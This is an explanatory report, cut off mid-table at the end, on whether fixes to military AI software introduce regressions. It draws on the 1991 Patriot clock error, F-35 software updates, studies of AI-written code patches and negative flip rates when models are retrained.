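# Do Fixes to Military AI Software Introduce New Errors?

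## What counts as a fix in military AI software

Military AI software is software that armed forces use to recognise, predict, steer or advise, and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. To fix its faults, armed forces repair code, retrain models on newer data, alter settings and give crews new instructions. Any of these changes can break something that worked before. Programmers have long tested for this in ordinary software, but such errors are harder to predict in a trained model because nobody can tell from inspecting it which of its answers a change will alter.

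Military AI software does several quite different jobs. Target recognition software finds and labels objects in sensor data. The US Navy, for example, runs detection models on unmanned underwater vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Navigation and guidance software steers a drone, sometimes all the way to its target. In Martyshchenko's *Found It, Struck It. Already Without an Operator*, a report for Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian soldier describes software that picks out a target from a kilometre away and guides the drone towards it, possibly before the pilot has seen it.

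Decision-support software gathers information and proposes actions. Ukraine's A1 AI Center is testing one such system, SPECTR. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*, it analyses battlefield data, automates headquarters tasks and predicts Russian manoeuvres. Language models do staff work such as drafting and sorting documents. The Pentagon gives its personnel commercial models through a service called GenAI.mil. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a trial of AI for handling classified material.

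### One drone and five places to change it

A hypothetical drone looks for armoured vehicles for an artillery crew. Its camera sends pictures to a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, set during training. For each vehicle, the model returns a label and a score between 0 and 1. When the score for "armoured vehicle" passes 0.6, the drone raises an alert. A separate program plots the alert on a map, and an operator decides whether to pass it to the artillery crew. The drone's fault is that it marks some tractors as armoured vehicles.

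A fix is any change to the code, model, settings or procedure that is meant to remove a known fault. A failure mode is one distinct way the system can go wrong, such as the tractor fault, overlooking a real armoured vehicle, or plotting a correct alert in the wrong field. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons that select or engage targets with some independence, also treats failure broadly. The causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines.

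The drone's developers and users could try to fix the tractor fault in five places. The times below are rough estimates for the invented drone, and the last column lists the testing recommended as good practice, which a hurried unit may skip.

| Place | Possible fix | Who can make it | Time | Testing that should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Correct a routine that merges a tractor and its trailer into one long shape | The developer, or a military team with the source code | Hours to write, days or weeks to release | Code review and regression tests |
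| Model weights and training data | Add labelled pictures of tractors and train again | Whoever holds the data, the labels and the computing power | Days to months | Scoring on pictures kept out of training, then field trials |
| Threshold or prompt | Raise the alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 | The developer, or the unit if the menu allows it | Minutes | The same tests as for a new model |
| Surrounding software | Have the map program hold back alerts from ploughed fields | The supplier of the camera, tracker or map | Days to months | Tests of the whole chain together |
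| Operators' procedure | Demand a second look from another angle | The commander | Hours for an order, months for new training | Exercises with real crews |

A regression test is rerun after a change to check that what worked before still works. Code suits such tests because a reviewer can read the altered lines and trace what else depends on them. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), requires reviewers to look for logical errors and subtle bugs before new code is added. It also requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers remain responsible for code that AI wrote, a point Harper (2026) highlights in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

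Retraining means fitting a model again, usually on more or newer data, to produce a replacement. Any of the model's weights may change, and there are no altered lines of code to review. In an exercise in the autumn of 2023, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, cut the time to update the underwater models from six months to a few days. That figure does not show how many new errors the updates introduced.

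The speed of a fix also depends on who has the data. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine will let up to 12 British firms train models on its combat footage, but only inside a protected Ukrainian system. A drone maker without such access may know what is wrong with its model but lack the images to correct it.

Retraining is also only one of many ways to alter an existing model. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, count 48 and complain that writers use "fine-tuning" for several different operations. In this report, the term means further training of an existing model to change particular behaviour.

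A threshold is much easier to change, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 stops alerts for every real armoured vehicle that scored 0.7 as well as for the tractor that scored 0.7. The counterpart in a language model is the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), a civilian proposal, recommends that developers rerun a fixed set of tests whenever the prompt template changes, just as they would for a new model version. A unit may otherwise assume that there is nothing to test because the model file stays the same.

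Changes to the surrounding software are the most likely to escape the notice of the people responsible for the model. If the camera's maker issues an update that sharpens the picture, the model receives pictures unlike those it was trained on, even though nobody has changed the model itself. A committee of the US National Academies that studied AI testing for the Air Force listed updates to sensor software among the things that can disrupt a model in this way. Testing everything downstream of every update is expensive, and some research on regression testing is about how to choose what to test. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding which combinations of modules need a full test when a module they rely on changes.

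Changing procedure can be the fastest fix, but it usually leaves the fault in the software. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a battery of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both crew. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US Army later changed its rules so that crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides when to fire. Crews still typically engage anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The new rule therefore protects an aircraft that the computer recognises as an aircraft, but the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A change that avoids a fault without removing it is a workaround, and many procedural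 fixes are workarounds.

A unit's configuration is the exact code, model, data, settings and procedure it is running. Two units with the same drone and the same model have different configurations if one has raised the threshold. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, calls for careful control of configurations to prevent regressions in systems that change after deployment.

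The Pentagon's rules for buying software may not ensure that program offices record everything that goes into each release of an AI system. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) applied those rules to a hypothetical targeting AI and, for comparison, an ordinary flight-planning program. Standard version control was enough for the flight planner. For the targeting AI, they found no clear requirement to record which data, training settings, weights and software went into each release. Without that record, a program office might be unable to explain a targeting failure or confidently return to a version that worked. One of the two authors made the main gradings alone, so the findings are an expert's reading of the rules, not a measurement of what offices do. The September instruction has since called for a record of models, versions and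 significant datasets used to generate or test software, but it does not list thresholds or crew procedures.

### Regression and what resembles it

A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. *RiskBlend* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, defines a regression fault in a trained model as a test case that the old model gets right and the updated model gets wrong, which researchers also call a negative flip. One such case is enough, however many others the update fixes. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules* instead calls an update a regression if the whole system's success rate does not rise. Its reference labels count even a tie as a regression, although its selection methods allow a tolerance, typically of five percentage points. Suppose an updated model correctly identifies a hundred tractors that the old model got wrong,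 but misidentifies one ambulance that the old model got right. The update contains a regression under the first definition but not the second. The first definition is better for weapons because the error on the ambulance may matter more than the corrections on the tractors.

Suppose the army updates a drone's software to stop it from wrongly marking tractors. If the drone still marks them, the fix has failed, but it hasn't necessarily introduced a new error. Crews may also report that the drone overlooks vehicles under camouflage nets. Perhaps it always did, and nobody noticed because false alarms about tractors took up everyone's attention. In that case, the update exposed an old fault rather than creating a new one.

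The surroundings may also have changed. Afdideh and colleagues separate two forms of this decline, which engineers call drift. In the first, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same, for example because snow falls or dirt builds up on the lens. In the second, the right answer itself changes. If the enemy began to mount guns on tractors, a picture that was correctly labeled "farmer" should now be labeled "target". Either form can be large. A Defense One article of December 2021, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, described a system whose real success rate was closer to 25 percent. The inputs had changed, so we can learn little about fixes from this case.

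Engineers can usually tell a regression from an old fault or a change in surroundings by running the old and new versions on the same saved footage. If the new version fails where the old one succeeds, the failure is a regression. If both miss the vehicles under nets, the fault was there before the update. If the old version does well on last year's footage but badly on this month's, the surroundings have changed. This method requires the old version, the footage and someone who knows the right answers, any of which may be lost during a campaign. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, a description of the software behind the Navy project, lists getting data off the vehicle among the military's basic requirements.

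Counting errors in the field before and after an update is a poor way to judge the update. Armed forces often retrain a model because conditions have changed, so the old and new models are used in different conditions. In Ukraine, those conditions shift every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. A rise in errors could therefore come from the update, from changes the enemy has made, or from both.

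### Why a better average can be a worse drone

Suppose the army tests its drone on 1,000 vehicles: 600 tractors, 380 armoured vehicles and 20 buses. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other figures.

| | Old model, errors | New model, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors (600) | 90 | 18 |
| Armoured vehicles (380) | 19 | 19 |
| Buses (20) | 0 | 6 |
| All vehicles (1,000) | 109 | 43 |
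| Share correct | 89.1% | 95.7% |

The retrained model is clearly better on average, but it mistakes nearly a third of the buses for armoured vehicles, which the old model never did. Perhaps the added pictures led it to use big rear wheels as the sign of a civilian vehicle, and buses don't have them. The test included so few buses that these six errors barely change the overall score. If the army had left buses out of the test, the new model would have scored 96.2 percent and the results would not have shown the danger.

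Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kapusta and colleagues use the definition of risk in the Pentagon's safety standard, which combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. The new model removes 72 tractor errors and adds six bus errors, so it does more harm than good if one bus error is more than twelve times as bad as one tractor error. A tractor carries a driver, while a bus may carry forty people. The risk also depends on the operators, who have learnt to doubt an alert that might be a tractor but have no reason yet to doubt one that is a bus. Missing a real armoured vehicle can also do harm, and the 2023 directive states explicitly that reducing failures does not mean never engaging.

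The mix of objects in the field can also change the balance of errors. According to a Pentagon advisory panel cited by Brookings, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks during the first 30 days of the 2003 war, while 41,000 aircraft sorties flew overhead. If a classifier mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would give 41 false alarms for nine real attacks. An error rate that looks negligible on a balanced test set could therefore lead to many friendly aircraft being shot down.

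### What evidence there is

Armed forces publish very little about how their AI performs, and even less about how it performs before and after an update. The Navy's figure measures time, not performance. War on the Rocks reported that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and made no statement about their status. Official directives are public and detailed, but they set out what testing should happen and don't include the results.

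Older automated weapons are better documented because their accidents led to inquiries. The Patriot inquiries show how software, missing radio equipment, firing rules and the crew's trust in the system combined to cause deaths. Those lessons apply well to AI, where crews must also judge a machine's advice in seconds, but poorly to retraining, because programmers wrote the older systems' rules by hand. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds that earlier scholars focused mainly on what military organisations did once a system was in service and neglected how it was bought and built, which is where many fixes begin.

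Laboratory studies have the opposite strengths. *RiskBlend*, for example, uses four public datasets, four kinds of update and five families of model. Because it has both versions of each model and the correct answers, it can count every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Such studies can show that updates cause regressions, and how. But the rates they find are specific to their datasets, which contain no enemy trying to deceive the model.

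Commercial systems fall somewhere in between. Their failures affect real users, often in public, and they closely resemble military systems for staff work because some of the products are the same. GenAI.mil offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI*, a blog post by the hardware supplier Sealevel. A bad update to one of those models could affect both office workers and staff officers, but it would reveal much less about a drone that mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles.

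## Repairs to code: the Patriot in 1991 and the F-35 today

When engineers repair code, they change lines that other people can read, so the effects should be easier to predict than those of retraining. Engineers still miss some effects, usually because the harm appears in a part of the program they did not change.

Suppose the developer of the drone that looks for armoured vehicles rewrites the routine that draws a box around each vehicle. The old routine passed on the bottom edge of the box, and the new one passes on the centre. Either choice is sensible, but the map program treats the point it receives as the spot where the vehicle meets the ground, so it now plots every alert too far away. This is a hidden dependence, in which one piece of code relies on an undocumented detail of another. The altered lines contain no mistake, so a reviewer who reads only those lines will miss the problem.

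A repair can also expose an error that another error had been cancelling. Suppose the drone's camera clock and navigation clock are both two seconds slow. The map program matches each picture to the drone's position by comparing the two times, and the match is right because both clocks are wrong by the same amount. If an engineer then corrects only the camera clock, the program pairs each picture with the place the drone reached two seconds later. At 20 metres a second, this puts every alert on the map 40 metres out.

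A more mundane problem is that a fix may not be applied everywhere it is needed. Programmers often repeat the same calculation in several places, and an engineer who corrects it may miss some of them. The old fault then survives in the missed copies, and if these interact with the corrected ones, the result can be worse than if none had been changed. According to one well-argued account, this happened to an American air-defence battery in the Gulf War.

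### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile, hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there never fired. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated and reported its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Its staff interviewed the office that maintained the software, read the relevant programs and recalculated the correction. Like those of the later Patriot inquiries, its findings apply more to the ordinary code around a trained model than to the model itself.

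To track a Scud, the Patriot's computer predicted where the missile would be at the radar's next look and processed only the echoes from a small region there, called the range gate. It confirmed the target as a Scud if an object appeared in the gate and dropped the track if nothing did. The computer based its prediction on the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moved the gate.

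The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, and that number has no exact form in binary, just as a third has no exact form in decimals. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it did its arithmetic, held 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article of July 1992, worked out what was lost. With 23 binary digits after the point, the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2^-20), which is too small by about one part in a million. Every converted time was therefore short by the same fraction. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the shortfall was

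360,000 × 2^-20 = 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO's table also gives 0.3433 seconds. The two accounts agree up to this point but differ on how a slow clock made the radar search in the wrong place.

GAO attributes the failure to a loss of precision in the conversion, which produced an error that grew with running time and made the range gate drift. Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, objected that this could not be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the system has been running. If both pulse times are short by one part in a million, the difference between them is also short by one part in a million, which is too small to matter.

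Skeel wrote that, according to further inquiries, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time when the Army adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract a time truncated by the old conversion from an accurate time produced by the new one, so the error no longer cancelled.

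The table shows the arithmetic for two pulses one second apart after 100 hours. The one-second gap is chosen for convenience, and any other gap would give practically the same error in the last row. The position error uses GAO's figure for a Scud's speed, 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second.

| Conversion used | Earlier pulse (seconds) | Later pulse (seconds) | Elapsed time (seconds) | Error in position |
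|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old routine for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 | Under 2 millimetres |
| New routine for both | 360,000.0000 | 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 | None |
| Old for the earlier, new for the later | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 | About 575 metres |

GAO does not describe a partial repair, and its explanation is missing a step that Skeel's supplies. But GAO's staff had examined the code, while Skeel did not name the people who answered those further inquiries. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that reconstructs the incident, presents both accounts but takes the partial repair from Skeel, so it does not independently confirm it. It also understates Skeel's argument by saying that the partial repair made the inaccuracy worse. On Skeel's reasoning, there would have been almost no inaccuracy in tracking without the mixture of repaired and unrepaired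 code.

Skeel's version seems more likely, because it is the only one that explains how a slow clock could misplace the gate. If it is right, the failure was a regression, because the subtraction worked while both times had the same error and failed once somebody made one of them more accurate. Running the old and new versions side by side for 100 hours would have shown this, but nobody has published such a test.

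GAO puts the shift of the range gate after 100 hours at 687 metres, while the table above gives 575. All the distances in GAO's table fit a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second (roughly 4,500 miles an hour), which is faster than the speed given in GAO's text. According to the Army, the Patriot lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which is about 137 metres in GAO's table. Both 575 and 687 metres are several times that, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

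The Army knew about the drift two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, Israeli forces sent data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. At that rate, 2.5 percent an hour, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this. They assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

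According to Saǧlam, the tapes left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority and reached Riyadh the next day. By 25 February the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and the corrected software did not arrive until 26 February.

The crew could have worked around the fault at any time by turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Installing new software meant shutting the battery down for at least an hour or two. Restarting every few hours would have kept the gate in place under either account of the fault, but the crew had no figure for how long the system could run before it needed a restart. They also had no measurements of their own, because American commanders had declined to use the data recorders they were offered.

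The missing correction may not have caused those 28 deaths. As Skeel noted, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when they tracked them. The difficulty of the engineers' work is less disputable. GAO counted six software modifications during the conflict, to a program that Skeel described as written 20 years earlier in assembly language, which spells out each step the machine takes. In such a program, a clock conversion is a handful of instructions that can look much like those around them, so finding all half a dozen conversions under wartime pressure was not easy.

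### How often repairs go wrong

Dhahran is one case, remembered because soldiers died. Measuring how often repairs go wrong requires checking every repair in a sample. Yin, Yuan and colleagues did this in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011) for four large operating systems: Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial one that had been in development for 12 years. They found that at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled repairs to faults that surfaced after release were incorrect and had affected users.

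Repairs to concurrency faults, which arise when parts of a program run at once and interfere with each other, were much riskier, and 39 percent of them were incorrect. Military software has many such parts, because cameras, trackers, radios and displays all run at the same time. Yin and colleagues also found that the people who wrote and reviewed the incorrect repairs often did not know the code well. Developers who had never touched the files made 27 percent of the incorrect repairs.

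These figures are the best starting point for the code around a military model, but they apply only roughly. "Incorrect" repairs include those that leave part of the original fault in place, as well as regressions. The code is also at least 15 years old, and automatic testing has spread since. A targeting system in a few dozen vehicles also lacks the millions of users who report faults in operating systems, so a similar share of bad repairs to its code could go unnoticed for longer.

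### Repairs written by AI

AI systems now do much of people's code repair. The Pentagon's September instruction has a person approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. That reviewer needs to know whether to expect more bad repairs than before, or different kinds.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a large trial called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that searched software for security holes and repaired them without human help. The final in 2025 covered 53 projects with about 54 million lines of code and 70 deliberately planted holes, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). *ATLANTIS* (2025), an account by one of the leading teams, reports that its system submitted plausible patches for 42 holes. The organisers inspected the patches manually and accepted 31, rejecting about a quarter.

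*SoK* (2026), a review of the whole competition, counts differently and puts the accuracy of two systems' patches at 83.8 and 79.2 percent. A third system reached 100 percent, probably because it filtered its patches strictly. Its checks included running each repaired program on generated inputs for five minutes to see whether it broke. The review sorts incorrect patches into repairs of the wrong cause, incomplete repairs and repairs that change what the program does. One patch of the last kind, to video software, produced wrong colours at the edges of the picture because the colour conversion uses neighbouring pixels, which the patch mishandled. This is the same kind of hidden dependence as the drone's bounding box, and false colours at the edges of an image can cause errors in a recognition model that later processes it.

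These were security repairs under competition rules. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) provides the clearest count of regressions in the strict sense. It gave seven AI coding agents 199 tasks on a program that compiles mathematical operations, and after each change reran the tests that the program had passed before. Claude Opus 4.7 broke at least one of those tests in 16.1 percent of tasks, down from 27.1 percent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 broke at least one in 23.6 percent, down from 36.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all four.

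Nearly all the tasks were to add new features, so the percentages do not measure repairs. They are probably also higher than they would be for ordinary code, because Yan and Kjolstad chose a program in which many functions share the same machinery and a small mistake can therefore affect many of them. The agents were better at adding something that fitted the existing structure than at changing that structure. The tasks that both of the strongest agents failed mostly required them to follow rules that hold throughout the compiler.

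*TDAD* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, every patch that broke something else also failed to fix the reported problem. If that held generally, developers could catch most regressions just by checking whether a repair works. But the result comes from a limited set of trials with particular models, and it covers only damage that the existing tests can detect. The Patriot's accurate clock routine would have passed a test of the clock, and the harm appeared only when a machine that had been running for days subtracted one time from another.

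*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four AI agents on 404 faults that could be fixed only by editing several places in the code, and their success fell sharply as those places lay further apart. Seven of the 12 faults that no agent repaired had been correctly located by at least one agent, so finding the fault was often not the obstacle. The two strongest agents, Claude Code and Codex, did reduce regressions on average. The Patriot's clock conversion, repeated in half a dozen places, is a scattered fault of this kind, so the repairs that human programmers got wrong in 1991 may be among those where AI needs the most checking.

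Laboratory tasks don't show what happens after people accept a change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined whether changes accepted into popular open-source projects needed repair within 30 days. Of 2,012 changes by AI agents, 3.68 percent did, against 2.34 percent of 4,063 changes by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for AI changes. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.10 to 2.39, but lies entirely above 1. Half of the repairs came in the first week.

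The difference between 3.68 percent and Yin and colleagues' 15 to 24 percent does not show that code has become several times safer, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted changes of every kind, not just repairs, and only faults that somebody noticed and corrected within a month. Their data come from the first half of 2025, so the agents are also old. The comparison between people and machines is sounder than either percentage because both groups worked on the same projects in the same months, but it is still imperfect, since people and agents may take on different jobs.

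In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied only repairs, using 1,210 that were written by AI agents and accepted into Python projects. They ran an automatic checker on the code before and after each repair. Most of the new problems it flagged were poor style or structure that makes later changes harder. Outright bugs were less common but often severe. Maintainers' acceptance of a repair was a weak indicator of the quality of the resulting code.

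Acceptance of an AI repair is better evidence that the repair is sound when reviewers are strict. When Meta tried an AI repair system for three months, people reviewed 80 percent of its repairs, and only 25.5 percent of all the repairs entered the company's code, according to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025). In open-source projects, earlier research cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found no recorded human review for 61.4 percent of AI changes. A military program office that uses the same model as Meta but reviews as little as those projects should expect more faults to get through.

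A repair can also open security holes, which an enemy will look for. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) compared patches by Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, with developers' patches for the same problems. The model introduced 135 confirmed new vulnerabilities, and the developers introduced 12. That ratio may not apply to current agents, because Llama 3.3 is an older model and worked alone, but all four agent systems in the study also introduced some vulnerabilities. The number of files that a patch altered was the most consistent warning sign.

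Military software stays in service for decades, so damage from repeated AI repairs may accumulate. Most tests of coding agents start from code that people wrote. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that such tests overstate how well agents keep performing when they build on their own earlier changes. A program that AI has repaired for years could be harder to repair safely than one would expect from the test scores, though nobody yet has decades of AI-maintained code to examine.

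### The F-35's updates since 2018

Among modern weapons, the F-35 has the fullest public record of software updates going wrong. Lockheed Martin builds this stealth fighter for the US armed services and their allies, and it reportedly runs on more than eight million lines of code. The record is evidence about updating complex software rather than about machine learning, because the public reports do not trace any of the faults below to a trained model. The record is still useful here because the software that surrounds a military model has similar problems of scale. It also comes from an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions and has reported on the aircraft year after year.

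In 2018 the F-35 programme began planning updates at six-month intervals, each combining repairs with new functions. By its fiscal 2020 report, DOT&E had concluded that this was not working and that changes meant to add functions or remove faults "often introduced stability problems and/or adversely affected other functionality".

The F-35 programme sent a release of software version 30R04 to the field after six months of testing and four test builds, and combat units found several faults in it. Engineers then built a replacement with repairs for 19 formal deficiencies and 37 lesser anomalies. The services had planned to field it in March 2020, but testers kept finding problems, and it arrived in July. Testers then found eight more deficiencies, two of them in the most severe category.

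Later versions also needed more test builds than planned. The figures come from the fiscal 2020 report and the latest one, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025.

| Version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | Release to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | July 2020, after an earlier faulty release |
| 30R05 | 4 | At least 7 | Cancelled |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | September 2021, five months late |
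| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022, on time but with some functions missing |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | Planned for March 2023, not released by September 2025 |

The number of extra builds doesn't measure regressions, because some builds finished functions that were late and others repaired faults that had been there all along. But DOT&E (2024) reported in February of that year that 30R08 had introduced new deficiencies in functions the programme had already delivered. In the same month the operational testers, who fly the aircraft as a squadron would, ordered a halt to their tests because of two critical deficiencies and general instability. Between March and May they reported four more deficiencies in the most severe category. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, many of these concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions.

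In fiscal 2025 the testers wrote 17 deficiency reports against 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. DOT&E again noted that many of the 17 involved functions that had worked before, which it called a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The newest build was more stable, however, and full operational tests began in September 2025.

This is direct evidence of regressions in a fielded weapon's software, found by people who had no stake in the update. It doesn't give a rate, because "many" is not a count and the office has not published how many changes went into 30R08 or how many earlier functions still worked. The public reports also omit classified results. The true number of faults could also be higher than reported, since pilots seldom record having to reset a system in flight.

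The tests did not always find damage. Testers dropped bombs and fired missiles to check whether version 30R06 had disrupted the weapons, and a four-aircraft trial with a laser-guided bomb succeeded. The programme's open deficiencies also fell from 941 in April 2018 to 871 in October 2020, and those in the most severe category fell from 102 to 10. Officials can downgrade a deficiency without repairing it, so these declines do not measure repairs alone. But they suggest that the programme kept introducing new faults while becoming less dangerous overall, much as the retrained drone did in its test on 1,000 vehicles.

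One obvious explanation was too little time for testing, so from December 2021, when 30R08 first flew, the programme allowed 12 months for each version instead of six. More than 45 months after that flight, 30R08 had still not reached the field. DOT&E blamed the delay on the development process and a lack of laboratories and test aircraft. The programme had expected to rely more on simulation but added little of it, so engineers found faults in flight, repaired them and flew again, a routine DOT&E calls "fly-fix-fly".

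New hardware made the shortage worse. The programme was fitting aircraft with new computers and displays called Technology Refresh 3. Most of the developers' test aircraft already had them, so few were left to test 30R08, which runs on the older hardware. The software for the new computers was also unstable. To steady it, the programme switched off some combat functions that already worked on older F-35s, and the services accepted new jets in that state from July 2024. In this report's terms that is a workaround with a serious drawback, since crews gave up working functions to get an aircraft stable enough to train on. By the end of September 2025 the services had received 158 such aircraft, none of them fit for combat.

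The F-35 as a whole is still usable. The Aviationist (2026), a military aviation website, points out that the new configuration accounts for about a fifth of the American fleet. More than 650 older jets were unaffected, and F-35s flew in that year's operations against Iran and Venezuela. An aircraft can fight well on an earlier version of its software while the next version has serious problems, which is a good reason to keep the earlier version.

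The programme has disputed the reports. In Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’*, the programme office complained that the test office had highlighted shortcomings "without adequately addressing the corrective actions" the programme had taken. The programme office said it had responded to every observation. Lockheed Martin called the information in the fiscal 2024 report "dated", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, and promised $350 million over five years for improvements, including better test laboratories.

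The complaint about age is partly fair. The fiscal 2025 figures in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) stop in September 2025, and the Pentagon did not publish them until March 2026. But the programme's own forecasts have been unreliable. Defense One's *The F-35 program’s software development isn’t getting any better, Pentagon report finds* reports that in early 2025 the programme's head at the time, Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, said it was working to deliver combat capability on the new hardware that year. Eight months later, the test office still counted none of the delivered jets with that hardware as combat-ready.

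Schmidt's successor no longer disputes the diagnosis. Masiello (2026), in *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*, told a Senate subcommittee in June that for years "software complexity outpaced available integration and test capacity". He said the programme was breaking that cycle by expanding its capacity, improving how it develops and tests software, and releasing updates on fixed dates. The six-month plan of 2018 also had fixed dates, and the test office judged that trying to meet them delayed the new functions. The new plan differs in promising more test capacity, and the number of old functions that fail in the next versions will be a fair measure of whether that capacity has arrived.

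## Retraining: how a more accurate model makes new mistakes

Retraining can change every weight in a model, so the new model may fail on cases unrelated to the fault the engineers meant to fix, even if it is more accurate overall. The evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments on public datasets.

### Why two good models fail on different cases

Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs a small batch of labelled pictures through the model, uses a formula called the loss to measure how wrong the answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times, taking the pictures in random order. In a large model, many combinations of weights give almost the same average loss. Which combination the training reaches depends on chance, and each produces errors on somewhat different pictures.

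Suppose the army trains its drone's model twice on the same pictures of vehicles. One model might recognise armoured vehicles mainly by their tracks, and the other mainly by their outline. Either cue works on most pictures, so the two models are equally accurate, but the first fails when mud covers the tracks and the second fails when a camouflage net hides the outline. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) suggest a similar explanation for models that classify text, in which each training run picks up a different subset of the useful patterns in the data.

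*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) showed how much chance can affect which errors a model makes. It compared two copies of ResNet-152, a widely used image-recognition network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3 percent of the test pictures in ImageNet, a public collection covering 1,000 kinds of object, but on 10.4 percent of the pictures one copy was right and the other wrong. Replacing one copy with the other would leave accuracy unchanged while introducing errors on about 5.2 percent of the pictures and correcting errors on as many others.

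A real update changes more than the starting weights, and each further change alters which pictures the model gets wrong. Training on new pictures shifts the boundaries between categories to fit them, and wrongly labelled pictures shift those boundaries the wrong way. A new category takes in some pictures that the model would previously have assigned to the old ones. A network with a new architecture (a different arrangement of layers) tends to learn different patterns from the same pictures.

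### Counting what an update fixes and breaks

The opposite of a negative flip is a positive flip, a case that the old model got wrong and the new model gets right. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate (NFR) as

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old answer right and new answer wrong]

where N is the number of test cases and the bracket counts 1 for each case that fits the description and 0 for every other case. The positive flip rate (PFR) has the same formula with "right" and "wrong" exchanged.

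The old model's correct answers consist of the cases that both models get right plus the negative flips. The new model's consist of the cases that both get right plus the positive flips. Subtracting one from the other gives

new accuracy − old accuracy = PFR − NFR.

A small rise in accuracy may be the net result of many corrected errors and many new ones. For example, retraining could raise a model's accuracy on a 10,000-image test from 90 to 92 percent by correcting 500 errors and introducing 300 new ones.

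| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
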